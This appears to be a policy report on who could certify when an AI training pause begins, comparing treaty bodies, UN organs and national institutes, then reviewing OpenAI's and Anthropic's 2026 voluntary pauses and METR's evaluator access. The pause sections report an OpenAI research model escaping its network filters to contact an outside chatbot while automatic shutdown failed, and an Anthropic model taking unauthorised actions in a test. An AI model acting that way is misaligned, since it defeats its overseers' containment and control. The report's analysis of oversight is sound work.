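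- Access: its staff can enter data centres, read records and question engineers in every country concerned, by the day training must stop.
- Skill: its staff can tell training from other work and can date the stop from the evidence.
- Acceptance: rivals would act on its finding even if they disliked it.

Governments that agree on a pause can give a certifying body its mandate in a single paragraph of text. Technical skill takes longer to build, because most people who can interpret a training cluster's job logs work for the companies that own such clusters. Acceptance by all the governments involved is probably the hardest to win, and it can conflict with the need for skill, since Beijing would be wary of an inspector who had spent five years at OpenAI, and Washington of one from Alibaba.

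### The Coalition Technical Body in the MIRI draft

In their MIRI draft, Scher and colleagues call the inspectorate the Coalition Technical Body (CTB). A Director-General runs it for a four-year term, renewable once. Its divisions track chips, check how their owners use them, oversee restricted research and handle intelligence from member states, among other things. If delay would be dangerous, the Director-General can change the training limits immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it.

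The United States and China would keep tight control of the CTB. As the Council's first members, they would fund the CTB and appoint its Director-General, whom they could recall. Each could veto any CTB decision. The CTB would have to give both governments everything it learned, unfiltered. Each government would also run its own verification effort, because Scher and colleagues believe both would insist on reaching their own conclusions. Member states would do much of the inspecting, while the CTB would set standards, collect declarations and coordinate the work.

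This design should win acceptance in Washington and Beijing, but partly because it makes unwelcome findings easy to block. The draft does not separate findings of fact from other decisions, so if the CTB concluded that B, a Chinese company, had trained until 4 March, China could probably veto that conclusion. The United States could do the same for an American company.

The draft does provide for certificates in other situations. One records the destruction of AI chips. Another concerns what the draft calls a Protective Action, which can be anything from sabotage to a military strike against a state or company trying to build superintelligence. The attacking state must stop once the coalition certifies that the dangerous activities have ceased. It must also stop if the target verifiably surrenders or destroys its chips, or if the attacker decides that the threat has passed.

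A state that wants to withdraw must spend its twelve-month notice period helping the CTB and the Council's members certify that it will be unable to build dangerous AI afterwards. It must hand over its larger chip clusters or make them permanently inoperable.

The articles that limit training and require states to register their chips do not provide for a certificate that training has stopped. A country could therefore get a certificate for stopping after an air strike but would get none for stopping on time as it had promised.

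Drafters could reuse the Protective Actions wording almost unchanged to certify the start of a pause, but they would have to decide who signs the certificate. The draft assigns the Protective Actions certificate to "the coalition", which means all the parties together. One government could keep the pause from officially starting whether the Executive Council or the CTB issued the certificate, because both members would have to agree in the Council and either could veto it in the CTB.

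The World Trade Organization addresses a similar problem by adopting a dispute panel's report unless all members, including the winner, agree to reject it. A pause agreement could likewise let the Director-General's certificate stand unless Washington and Beijing both rejected it. The two governments might object, since their vetoes make the CTB tolerable to them, but they might accept the rule for one finding of fact if they kept their vetoes over everything else.

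### Getting inspectors ready before the first day

A body created by a treaty can't inspect anything on the treaty's first day. The MIRI draft would create the CTB along with the agreement. The United States and China would then have to agree on a Director-General and a budget, after which the Director-General would have to hire staff, find offices and buy equipment. But the draft's timetable calls for monitoring the largest clusters on Day 1, so in practice national inspectors and intelligence agencies would have to do that work.

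The usual remedy is a preparatory commission, a temporary body that signatories set up before a treaty takes effect. It writes the inspection manuals, recruits and trains staff, and hands everything over to the permanent organisation. Two states can instead each prepare their own inspectors, as the United States and the Soviet Union did for the INF Treaty, which eliminated their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres.

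| Treaty | Opened for signature | Preparation | Entry into force | First inspections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty | December 1987 | The United States created its On-Site Inspection Agency in January 1988 | 1 June 1988 | 1 July 1988 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | January 1993 | A preparatory commission first met in February 1993 | 29 April 1997 | June 1997 |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | September 1996 | Signatories set up a preparatory commission in November 1996 | Not yet in force | None |

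The preparatory commission for the Chemical Weapons Convention had more than four years to prepare, far longer than anyone would want to wait for an AI pause. Even so, inspectors did not start work until about five weeks after the convention took effect, partly because states had thirty days to submit their first declarations.

The test ban commission is a temporary body, but it has built most of a worldwide network of seismic and other monitoring stations, which detected all six of North Korea's announced nuclear tests. Host countries allow the stations under arrangements separate from the test ban treaty, which has not entered into force. Because the treaty is not in force, the commission cannot send inspectors to the site of a suspected explosion. A temporary commission for an AI pause would likewise be unable to inspect data centres unless the signatories applied the inspection clauses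 provisionally or invited its staff in.

Developers can also keep training while inspections are being prepared. If preparation began only when governments signed, and took as long as it did for the INF Treaty, B could complete two 100-day training runs before the first inspection. Governments would do better to begin preparing before they agree to a pause. They did something similar while negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention, when they rehearsed inspections at their own factories.

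In the third stage of Scher and colleagues' proposed path to an agreement, the United States and China test ways to check how chips are used. Binding limits follow in the fourth stage. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures, and that countries with national AI institutes build the technical capacity together. Both steps are easier to start now because neither commits anyone to a pause.

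### A joint commission or a new agency

A joint US-China commission would be the quickest international body to create. The two governments could each appoint a co-chair and agree to treat the pause as started once both co-chairs had signed a statement saying so, though nobody could break a tie if they disagreed. Washington and Moscow ran several such commissions under their nuclear treaties, beginning with the Standing Consultative Commission of 1972. Officials met in private to work out procedures and raise complaints, but each government still judged for itself whether the other was complying.

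The technical skill of a commission certifying a pause would depend on whom the governments sent. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) describes what went wrong with the first official US-China talks on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024. Diplomats and National Security Council staff ran the talks, rather than institutions with technical knowledge of frontier models and authority over them. The channel did not continue after the American president changed. A commission would need engineers among its members and a legal basis that did not depend on who was president.

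An agency modelled on the IAEA could have its own permanent inspectors and a head who reported facts without asking either rival's permission. The IAEA's Board of Governors decides most questions by simple majority, and no member has a veto. But the IAEA took a long time to build. President Eisenhower proposed it in December 1953, its statute took effect in July 1957, and its inspectors made their first safeguards visit, to a research reactor in Norway, in 1962.

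The IAEA is also a limited precedent for inspecting superpowers, because the United States and China, as recognised nuclear-weapon states, accept its safeguards only at civilian sites they have chosen to offer. The OPCW, its counterpart for chemical weapons, is a more encouraging precedent. Its inspectors verified the destruction of the last declared American chemical weapons in 2023, and they also work in China, where Japan is disposing of munitions it abandoned during the Second World War.

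The American law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. If Congress put the same clause into a law on AI inspections, a president could close any data centre to inspectors, and China would presumably claim the same right. The agreement should at least provide that a site does not count as stopped if inspectors could not enter it.

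### The UN Secretary-General and the Security Council

The UN Charter allows the Secretary-General to take on tasks from the Security Council or the General Assembly, and in 1988 the Secretary-General set the hour of the Iran-Iraq ceasefire. To certify an AI pause, he would have to borrow all his experts. The UN Scientific Advisory Board has advised him on how outsiders might verify AI development by monitoring or modifying the hardware, but it has no inspectors. The UN's new scientific panel on AI publishes assessments of the technology, but covers only non-military uses. The United States voted against appointing the panel's members, which suggests that it would be reluctant to let the UN decide when a pause had begun.

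A certifier could borrow experts, as the UN Secretary-General can when investigating alleged uses of chemical or biological weapons. He can draw on a list of specialists and laboratories that member states nominate. When Syria asked for an investigation in March 2013, he announced one within days, but the team did not reach Damascus until August because the UN and Syria could not agree on where it could go. The team's job was to find out whether chemical weapons had been used, but not by whom. A certifier could have a similarly narrow remit, but it could not wait five months for access.

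The Security Council is the only candidate that can give inspectors a mandate that binds every country. It did so after the Gulf War, when it ordered Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and set up a special commission, UNSCOM, to inspect. The first inspectors were in Iraq within about six weeks. But Iraq had just lost a war and had no veto. Any of the five permanent members (the United States, China, Britain, France and Russia) could veto a resolution on whether training had stopped, so the vote could fail even if the United States and China agreed. The Council would be more useful if it voted once, in advance, to endorse the agreement and left another body to decide whether training had stopped.

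Many of UNSCOM's inspectors were on loan from governments, and its later history shows the risk of that arrangement. Press reports in 1999 that American intelligence had used the commission to eavesdrop on Iraq's leaders badly damaged its reputation. That December, the Security Council replaced it with a body whose inspectors worked for the UN. Governments would be similarly tempted to spy through an AI inspectorate, since its inspectors would work close to their rivals' most valuable secrets.

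### American, British and Chinese institutions

Governments already employ people who test frontier models. The best-known American group is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. In a June 2025 statement, the department gave the centre its present name and told it to make voluntary agreements with AI developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security. The department also told it to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology, so China would be unlikely to see it as a neutral certifier.

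According to Asia Society, CAISI has more expertise in testing frontier models than any other part of the US government. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI let it evaluate their models. But it doesn't license models or control their release, and its position is fragile. In April 2026 the White House forced out its new director after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told it to stop publishing its evaluations while the government implemented a new executive order.

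That order sets up classified tests, led by the national security agencies with CAISI's help, to identify models with dangerous cyber capabilities. It encourages developers to give the government up to 30 days' access before release, but they can refuse. Asia Society also points to the National Nuclear Security Administration, which has tested Anthropic's models in a top-secret setting since April 2024 for their ability to help someone make nuclear or radiological weapons. If an American inspection team had to handle secret material, some of its members could come from that agency.

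CAISI's staff can measure what a finished model can do, and might notice that one had improved when it shouldn't have. But to establish that a cluster has stopped training, they would need to learn how to read power meters and job logs, and they would need a law or agreement giving them access to the site.

Britain's AI Security Institute has a similar role and limits. It is not a regulator, according to the government's introductory paper, which was published when it was still called the AI Safety Institute. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and depends on companies' cooperation for access to their models. Its inspectors might seem less self-interested than CAISI's because Britain has no company as close to the frontier as the leading American ones, though Beijing would probably still see them as part of an American intelligence alliance.

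China has stronger legal powers over its AI companies, but it has spread them across many institutions. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) describes a system of mandatory registration and testing that Chinese regulators have built over four years. The generative AI rules that took effect in August 2023 apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt models that a company develops but doesn't offer to the public. The Cyberspace Administration, which leads on these rules, can therefore hold back a chatbot's launch, but the rules don't give it control over an internal training run.

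Asia Society lists several other Chinese bodies that could claim authority over AI: the ministries for industry, science, foreign affairs, state security and public security, the planning commission, and the armed forces. The China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of research institutions, acts as a counterpart to foreign AI institutes but does not regulate anyone. Asia Society concludes that Beijing still has no body clearly empowered to evaluate the risks of frontier AI. An American inspector with a question about a data centre on the first day of a pause might therefore not know which ministry to contact.

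Asia Society finds that in both countries, the people who understand frontier models are usually not the people with authority. For a pause, each government could fix this by appointing one official with the power to secure access and assigning the engineers to that official. Doing so before negotiating a date would be sensible.

### The EU AI Office and the network of institutes

The European Union's AI Office, unlike the other institutes, is backed by a law that requires developers to report large training runs. Under the AI Act, the EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission, which the AI Office serves, within two weeks of reaching that threshold or of learning that it will. At 50 per cent utilisation, B's cluster would reach the threshold in about 57 hours (author's arithmetic).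 A company planning such a run knows in advance that it will reach the threshold, so its notice should come early in the run or before it begins.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to enforce the rules. It can demand documents, evaluate a model with access to its source code if necessary, appoint independent experts, and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers apply to American and Chinese companies that offer their models in Europe.

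Notices filed under the EU AI Act would help more with establishing a baseline than with certifying a start date. They could give the certifier a partial list of large training runs in progress, but developers have no duty to report when a run ends. Companies also do not have to report models they never intend to bring to the European market. The Act does not entitle the AI Office to inspect data centres in Texas or Inner Mongolia, and the US government, which has repeatedly attacked European regulation of American technology companies, would be unlikely to grant it that right.

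National institutes also cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Ten founding members, including the United States, Britain and the European Commission, launched it under a different name in San Francisco in November 2024. Members have run joint tests to see whether different teams get the same results from the same model, and inspectors from several countries would need such practice. But the network is a forum with no power to inspect anyone, and China was not a founding member.

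### One joint certificate or two national findings

A joint certificate would give everyone the same date. This matters especially to those who rely on the pause without taking part in the inspections, such as the government of a smaller country that has told its own companies to stop because the United States and China have. The certificate would also commit both governments to one statement, making it harder for either to claim later that it was never convinced. But a government having second thoughts could delay its signature without accusing anyone of wrongdoing.

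Under a system of parallel findings, an American team would inspect Chinese developers and report to Washington, while a Chinese team would inspect American developers and report to Beijing. Scher and colleagues note that the INF and START treaties worked much like this. Each government could rely on its own inspectors, and neither could suppress the other's findings. The teams could also start sooner, because each country would only have to organise its own people.

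Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, favours a looser kind of parallel action. He thinks that binding, enforceable agreements are probably impossible for now, and that each country should make its own AI safer for the sake of its own security. Talks would show each side how well the other understands the risks. This approach could help governments prepare for a pause but wouldn't be enough to start one. If China merely announced that B had stopped, Washington would have no better evidence than B's own word.

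The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 and usually called Plan A, combines national control with inspection by the other side. It is a scenario that the project recommends rather than predicts. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), each country would regulate its own companies, without a global regulator, and everyone could verify what the others were doing.

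Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains how the United States and China would share the work. Auditors from both countries would watch the factories that make AI chips. The governments would also trace existing chips and move them to licensed data centres. The project expects them to find 98.5 per cent of these chips. Each country's auditors would inspect the other's data centres, mainly to check that monitoring equipment was in place and that nobody had tampered with it, so that both governments could see what the chips were doing. Alexander, who contributed some of the plan's text, expects the equipment to take one to two years to get ready.

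That leaves a gap, because Plan A begins with a pause. According to *Executive summary: AI 2040 (Plan A)*, an unofficial guide, the countries declare their computing infrastructure, the whole world temporarily stops new training runs, and training resumes under joint rules after long negotiations. Inspectors would probably enforce the halt by checking that chips were doing only inference. In *total research transparency would be nice* (2026), a researcher at the evaluator METR describes the first deal as a crude stopgap that governments put together in a rush. Somebody would have to certify the start of that pause with the tools available at the time.

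With no common regulator, the pause would presumably start when each government was satisfied that the other had stopped. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, pictures continuing cooperation rather than officials signing a treaty and going home. He compares it to the wartime cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union, with hundreds of officials on each side in constant contact (interview highlights in Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). They could probably agree on a date within hours while relations were good, but there might be little written record of the agreement if relations soured.

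Kokotajlo also now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. The two countries would then pause on different dates, and China would want to inspect the American pause before starting its own.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes the plan for leaving so much to negotiation, with no procedure for settling disagreements between the American and Chinese governments. In one episode, set in 2031, the two countries' regulators disagree over whether a new training method is safe, and their presidents end up bargaining and threatening each other by phone. The critic doubts that any procedure would be acceptable to both Washington and Beijing. One of the plan's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to add, and that research transparency would improve on the status quo even without more structure.

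That reply is reasonable for questions such as which training methods to ban, because nobody can foresee them all. It is less persuasive for the start date, which is a narrow question of fact. Governments can agree on how to answer it before they know which answer they will want.

Parallel inspection does not remove the need for trust either. As *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* points out, each side must still trust the other's declared baseline, the monitoring hardware, the inspectors and the standards of evidence. The standards of evidence matter most for the start date. If the American team accepted electricity readings as proof of a stop and the Chinese team insisted on checked logs, they could reach different results from the same facts.

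Each team's finding covers only one company, so someone also has to combine the two teams' intervals into a single one that dates when both companies had stopped.

The test ban treaty is a model for a compromise. Its technical secretariat collects the data and shares it with every member, but the states themselves make the final judgement on whether an event was a nuclear explosion. In a pause, both teams could follow the same manual and put their evidence in a shared file. Each government would then issue its own finding in a standard form, and a small joint secretariat would combine the two intervals using a formula set in the agreement. The secretariat would need so little discretion that neither government should have much reason to fear it. Either government could still refuse to issue a finding, so the agreement would need a deadline after which the other's evidence counted by default.

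Paired teams of this kind look like the best option for a pause in the next year or two, because they can use existing government staff and need only a short agreement. A permanent agency would be better for a pause meant to last decades, since other countries will eventually want a finding from someone other than the two powers with the most to gain.

| Candidate | Mandate | Access | Skill | Acceptance |
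|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition Technical Body | In a draft only, and not for the start | Broad, once the treaty is in force | Has to recruit | Good in Washington and Beijing, which both have vetoes |
| Joint US-China commission | Quick to write | Whatever both governments allow | Depends on whom they send | Good until they disagree |
| New agency on the IAEA model | Needs a treaty | Strong on paper | Takes years to build | Possible, with its own staff |
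| UN Secretary-General | The Council or Assembly could give him one | By invitation | Borrowed | Doubtful in Washington |
| UN Security Council | Can bind every state | None that a permanent member opposes | Borrowed | Any of five vetoes can block it |
| CAISI | None for a pause | Voluntary, to models | Strong on models, little tested on clusters | Poor in Beijing |
| UK AI Security Institute | None for a pause | Voluntary, to models | Similar to CAISI's | Doubtful in Beijing |
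| Chinese agencies | Over public AI services | Chinese companies only | Scattered | Poor in Washington |
| EU AI Office | Over models on the EU market | Documents and models, but not foreign data centres | Better suited to models than clusters | Poor in Washington |
| International network of institutes | None | None of its own | Pooled from its members | Doubtful in Beijing |
| Paired American and Chinese teams | Needs a short agreement | Each inspects the other's companies | Available soonest | Good, since each government relies on its own team |

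## Voluntary company pauses: self-declared dates, triggers and outside evaluators

Companies can stop training before governments choose a certifier. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced four unilateral pauses or delays between them. Each time, the company alone decided what would stop and when work would resume, and nobody reported that an outsider had confirmed the dates. The announcements are evidence of how much a developer discloses about a stop when no agreement requires it to.

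### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI revealed its first pause on 18 August, when it was mostly over. After the attack on Hugging Face, the company halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August, as were many jobs involving an upcoming model called Astra. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued. So did other research and work on customer products, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

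The post doesn't give the first or last day of the two-week pause. OpenAI wrote about it as finished, so it must have begun by 4 August, but news reports don't narrow the date down much further. The Los Angeles Times puts the halt in July, while Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, puts it in August. The headline of Constellation Research's *OpenAI* refers to the pause in the future tense.

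A single start date would have been an approximation anyway, because OpenAI stopped and restarted jobs at different times. Right after the attack, it shut down jobs in its research clusters that let a frontier model execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more restricted way to execute code, then went through the remaining jobs one by one.

OpenAI announced its second pause on Friday, 25 September. It covered training, evaluations and any use of tools by its most capable models. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) links the pause to an escape on 20 September, when an internal research model found a gap in the network's filters and contacted an outside chatbot for help with a research question.

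The coverage therefore gives two possible start dates for the pause. The Los Angeles Times dates the decision to the Friday, a few hours after OpenAI disclosed several other incidents from the summer. TechSpot dates the cause to 20 September but doesn't claim that the wider halt began then. The announcement date is better supported, but neither report establishes when the last run covered by the pause ended. If B's cluster had trained through the five days between these dates, it could have done about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP (author's arithmetic).

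The escape also shows why a certifier should date a stop from the end of the job, however promptly managers ordered it. According to TechSpot, OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. In that time B's cluster would do 4.4 × 10^23 FLOP, more than four times the MIRI draft's limit for post-training.

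OpenAI set no end date for the September pause. It said it would resume after checking its fixes and testing its own systems by attacking them. It also planned to abandon the run that had escaped and start over, which is more than most pause proposals would require of a developer with a nearly finished model.

### Anthropic's pause and its later delay

In the days before 2 September, Anthropic disclosed its own summer pause. Nolan reports that the company had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents that came to light in late July. In one, its Mythos 5 model took unauthorised actions during a test by Britain's AI Security Institute. This halt may have overlapped with OpenAI's in early August, but neither company published the dates needed to check.

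Both companies asked METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, to review the incidents. That work concerned what the models had done and why, not when training stopped. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who now runs a standards group, told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the start of its next model's pretraining to January. He attributed the delay to higher standards of security and alignment and said that no incident had prompted it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* adds that he would extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied by January, and that Anthropic had also held back full internal use of one frontier model and general release of new ones.

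Investors had heard about the delay a month earlier. Tech Trenches' sceptical commentary *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic's share prospectus of 26 October listed a recent decision to delay a new base model "for more than a month" among the risks to the business.

| Company and period | What stopped | Stated start | Disclosed | What continued | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
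| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release, for two weeks; the largest planned run for longer | None | 18 August | Smaller runs, evaluations, other research, customer products | Of the attack, with no reported check of the dates |
| Anthropic, summer | Training of unreleased models, for several weeks | None beyond "following" the July incidents | By 2 September | Training outside the pause, which covered only some advanced models | Of the incidents, with no reported check of the dates |
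| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluations and tool use by the most capable models | None beyond the announcement | 25 September | Work with less capable models | None reported |
| Anthropic, autumn | Pretraining of the next model | "November", with no day | 26 October to investors, 30 November in an essay | Smaller research | None reported |

### A postponed run has no stopping time

A training run that never began leaves no last checkpoint, job log or drop in electricity use that an inspector could date. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) calls Anthropic's decision a pause, but in the passage it quotes, Amodei uses the more accurate word "delayed".

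As Tech Trenches argues, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date. An investigator could reconstruct it from chip reservations, budgets and messages written before the decision. Even a genuine plan is weak evidence that training would have started on time, because big engineering projects often start late. A company whose training data wasn't ready could describe an ordinary delay as restraint. Amodei says the delay freed staff to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems. That would show that Anthropic used the time well, but not when training would otherwise have started.

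The published dates, "at least six weeks, from November to January", are also imprecise. They could describe a delay of exactly six weeks ending in January, which would put the original start no earlier than 20 November. They would also fit if Anthropic had planned to begin on 1 November, in which case the delay would be at least 61 days (author's arithmetic).

An outsider could still confirm that no covered pretraining took place between two dates, using the same methods that inspectors would use after a run had stopped. A joint pause should therefore prohibit training during a stated period and give no credit for abandoned plans, since such credit would encourage every developer to claim that it had been about to start a very large run.

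### Pauses that begin when something happens

A pause can also start with an event instead of a day in the calendar. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett set out an early scheme of this kind in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). It works as follows:

1. Developers or outside evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and development.
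3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause related work.
4. Researchers study the capability and put safeguards in place.
5. Developers resume once they meet agreed safety thresholds.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of a pause. In the loosest, developers pause voluntarily under public pressure. In the other three, they sign an agreement among themselves, hire one auditor to test everyone's models, or obey a law that requires the tests and the pause.

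A trigger prevents the rush that an announced date would cause, because nobody knows when the next failed test will come. But a certifier could treat any of several events as the start of the pause. The model acquires the capability during training, somebody later tests for it, the developer then accepts the result, and rivals hear about it last.

In a real example of the gap, OpenAI determined on 7 August that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities and told the public in a post on 18 August. Rivals bound to pause on learning of such a result would have had eleven more days to train if they had learned of it only from the post. B's cluster could do 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP in that time (author's arithmetic), more than it needed to finish its 100-day run in the earlier example.

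The agreement would therefore need a deadline, in hours, for notifying rivals. It would also need a fixed timetable for tests, so that a developer couldn't avoid a bad result by postponing the test. The single-auditor version meets both requirements best, because an auditor who runs the test and sends the notices knows first-hand when each happened and would be well placed to certify the start of the pause.

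Other triggers depend on what competitors do. In June Anthropic promised to slow down if every rival did the same. That condition could in principle be met, so Tech Trenches is too harsh in calling the promise "a pledge that never has to be kept". But without a certifier to establish that every rival had slowed down, Anthropic could always say in good faith that it didn't know whether they had.

Amodei has also suggested checkpoints based on capability. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* says that a model that reached a defined level would need evidence of specific safety properties before it could advance or go into use. Training would stay halted until the developer produced good enough evidence. Someone outside the company would have to judge when the model reached the level and when the evidence was sufficient, or the developer would itself decide when the pause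 started and ended.

### When the 14 days begin

Anthropic's new waiting period restricts how a finished model may be used, rather than pausing training. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it in research meant to make future models more capable, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. Work on safety, security and alignment is exempt. The concern is recursive self-improvement, in which each model helps build a better successor, faster each time. Amodei wants a law requiring a longer wait of 60 to 90 days.

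The wait starts when training ends, but training ends in stages. Suppose a model finishes pretraining on 1 May and post-training on 20 May, and customers get it on 15 June. A 14-day wait would end on 15 May, 3 June or 29 June, depending on which event counts. These starting points span 45 days, so the choice of event matters more than the length of the wait. The ambiguity would be less serious with a 90-day wait, but still large. The Straits Times reports the 60-to-90-day figure without specifying which event starts the wait.

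The most natural reading of "after training" is the end of post-training, but a developer can always add another round and would then have to decide whether the clock restarts. A checkpoint saved partway through training might already be a capable research assistant, and a rule that covered only the first 14 days after training wouldn't literally stop the developer from using it before training ended.

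Drafters could avoid most of this by starting the wait when an outside evaluator receives the developer's notice that training has finished. Until the wait ended, the developer couldn't use any version of the model for capabilities research. A developer that sent its notice late would only delay its own permission to do that research, much as Iran delayed its own sanctions relief if it was slow to complete its checklist.

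It is harder to check what happens during the wait. Electricity records don't show whether a model is helping with security work or designing its successor. An evaluator would need logs of who used the model and for what. Tech Trenches objects that Amodei's essay doesn't say that anyone will check the 14 days or publish such a log, and that the exemption for safety work lets Anthropic decide for itself what counts. If the rule is an experiment, as Amodei calls it, Anthropic would learn more from it by letting an outsider read the logs.

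### Limits measured by perplexity

On 30 November, the day of Amodei's essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that the suggested yardstick, from chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, is perplexity. It measures how well a model predicts text. For a text of N tokens,

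perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ ),

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the i-th token before seeing it. A model that always gave the correct token a one-in-eight chance would have a perplexity of 8. A perfect predictor would score 1, so a falling number means a better model.

The figure is useful to a certifier because anyone with a model and a test text can calculate it, even for a half-trained model. If the limit were 8, and one saved checkpoint scored 8.01 and the next 7.99, the model would have crossed the limit between them, so an evaluator could date the start of the pause to within one checkpoint interval. By contrast, OpenAI's proposal contains no numerical threshold, timeline or enforcement body, as Tech Trenches notes.

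Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Anthropic, 2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

His last point is important for a pause because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at tasks without improving its predictions of ordinary text. A perplexity limit would therefore have the same loophole as an agreement that covers only pretraining.

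The developer would also want the model to look worse than it is. It could leave out training data that resembles the test text, or give the evaluator a deliberately damaged checkpoint. A secret test defeats most people who cheat for a high mark, but it would not detect a damaged checkpoint, so the evaluator would need to take the checkpoint directly from the training system. Companies also divide text into tokens differently, so a fair comparison would have to measure how well each model predicts text per character or per byte.

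Perplexity could be a useful measure alongside the amount of computation and tests of what the model can do, but a pause triggered by perplexity alone looks too easy to avoid.

### What METR can see at Anthropic

METR comes closer than any other outside group to having the access a certifier would need. In his September essay, Amodei described embedded evaluators as the key to verifying any commitment on pacing and compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access.

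CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. These limits wouldn't prevent them from determining when training stopped, as long as they could read job logs and question the engineers who run the clusters.

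METR controls most of what it publishes. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices, but it can insist on narrowly defined redactions. METR may dispute a redaction in public without revealing the redacted material. Other evaluators have weaker terms. SecureBio, which studies biological risks, is in the lowest of three tiers and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Days before the announcement, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers published.

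METR has said that it relies on donations and doesn't take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially.

METR has already shown that it can work from a company's internal records. It studied Anthropic's data and interviewed staff from 12 August to 29 October, and on 5 November it published an estimate that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Such redactions make an estimate harder for readers to judge. They would be less of a problem for a certificate, which has to include only a time, a list of sites and the kinds of evidence behind them.

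*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few people and its staff are too close to the companies. METR acknowledges strong social ties and works in a shared research centre that also hosts some AI company employees. An accountant with similar ties would probably have to step aside. Gyges also objects that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has there.

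He was writing a month before the October terms, which address some of his concerns about publication but not the others. Friendship between an evaluator and a company is probably less dangerous when the question is whether a job ended at 11:40 than when it is whether a model is safe, because others can check the answer against records. Revocable access is a bigger problem for promises of restraint that copy a rival's than for a well-drafted contract, which could provide that a certificate lapses as soon as the evaluator loses access and that rivals are told the same day. Staffing is harder to solve, because six people can't watch every cluster around the clock at one company, let alone five.

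Anthropic could test how well this would work by asking METR to confirm that no covered pretraining took place before January, and to publish the day such pretraining starts. Nobody's security depends on that date, so mistakes would do little harm.

### Auditors, cloud companies and an industry body

A joint pause among companies would need the same access everywhere. Several kinds of organisation could help METR or take its place.

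Commercial auditors routinely check whether a sale belongs in December or January by comparing a company's books with delivery notes and bank records. The same practice would be useful for checking the dates in job logs. Auditors have more staff than any non-profit evaluator but less experience of frontier training, and the company they are checking normally pays them. Anthropic has also hired Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, for evaluations and adversarial testing, though Faculty has more limited access than METR.

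Cloud companies could provide good evidence of when a pause started, but they would be poorly placed to certify it. They hold some of the best records, which show how many chips a customer was using and when, and the customer can't edit its bills. However, they don't always know what the chips were computing, and they have interests of their own. Amazon and Google both own part of Anthropic and rent computing capacity to it, and Google trains rival models. Developers that run their own data centres have no outside cloud company keeping these records.

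An industry body could keep an evaluator from depending on a single company for payment. The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, already works on shared safety practices. If every party to a pause paid into a common fund, and the fund hired the evaluator for a fixed term, no single company could threaten to hire a different one. The companies would still choose the evaluator together, and they would need to do so before any of them knew whether the findings would be embarrassing.

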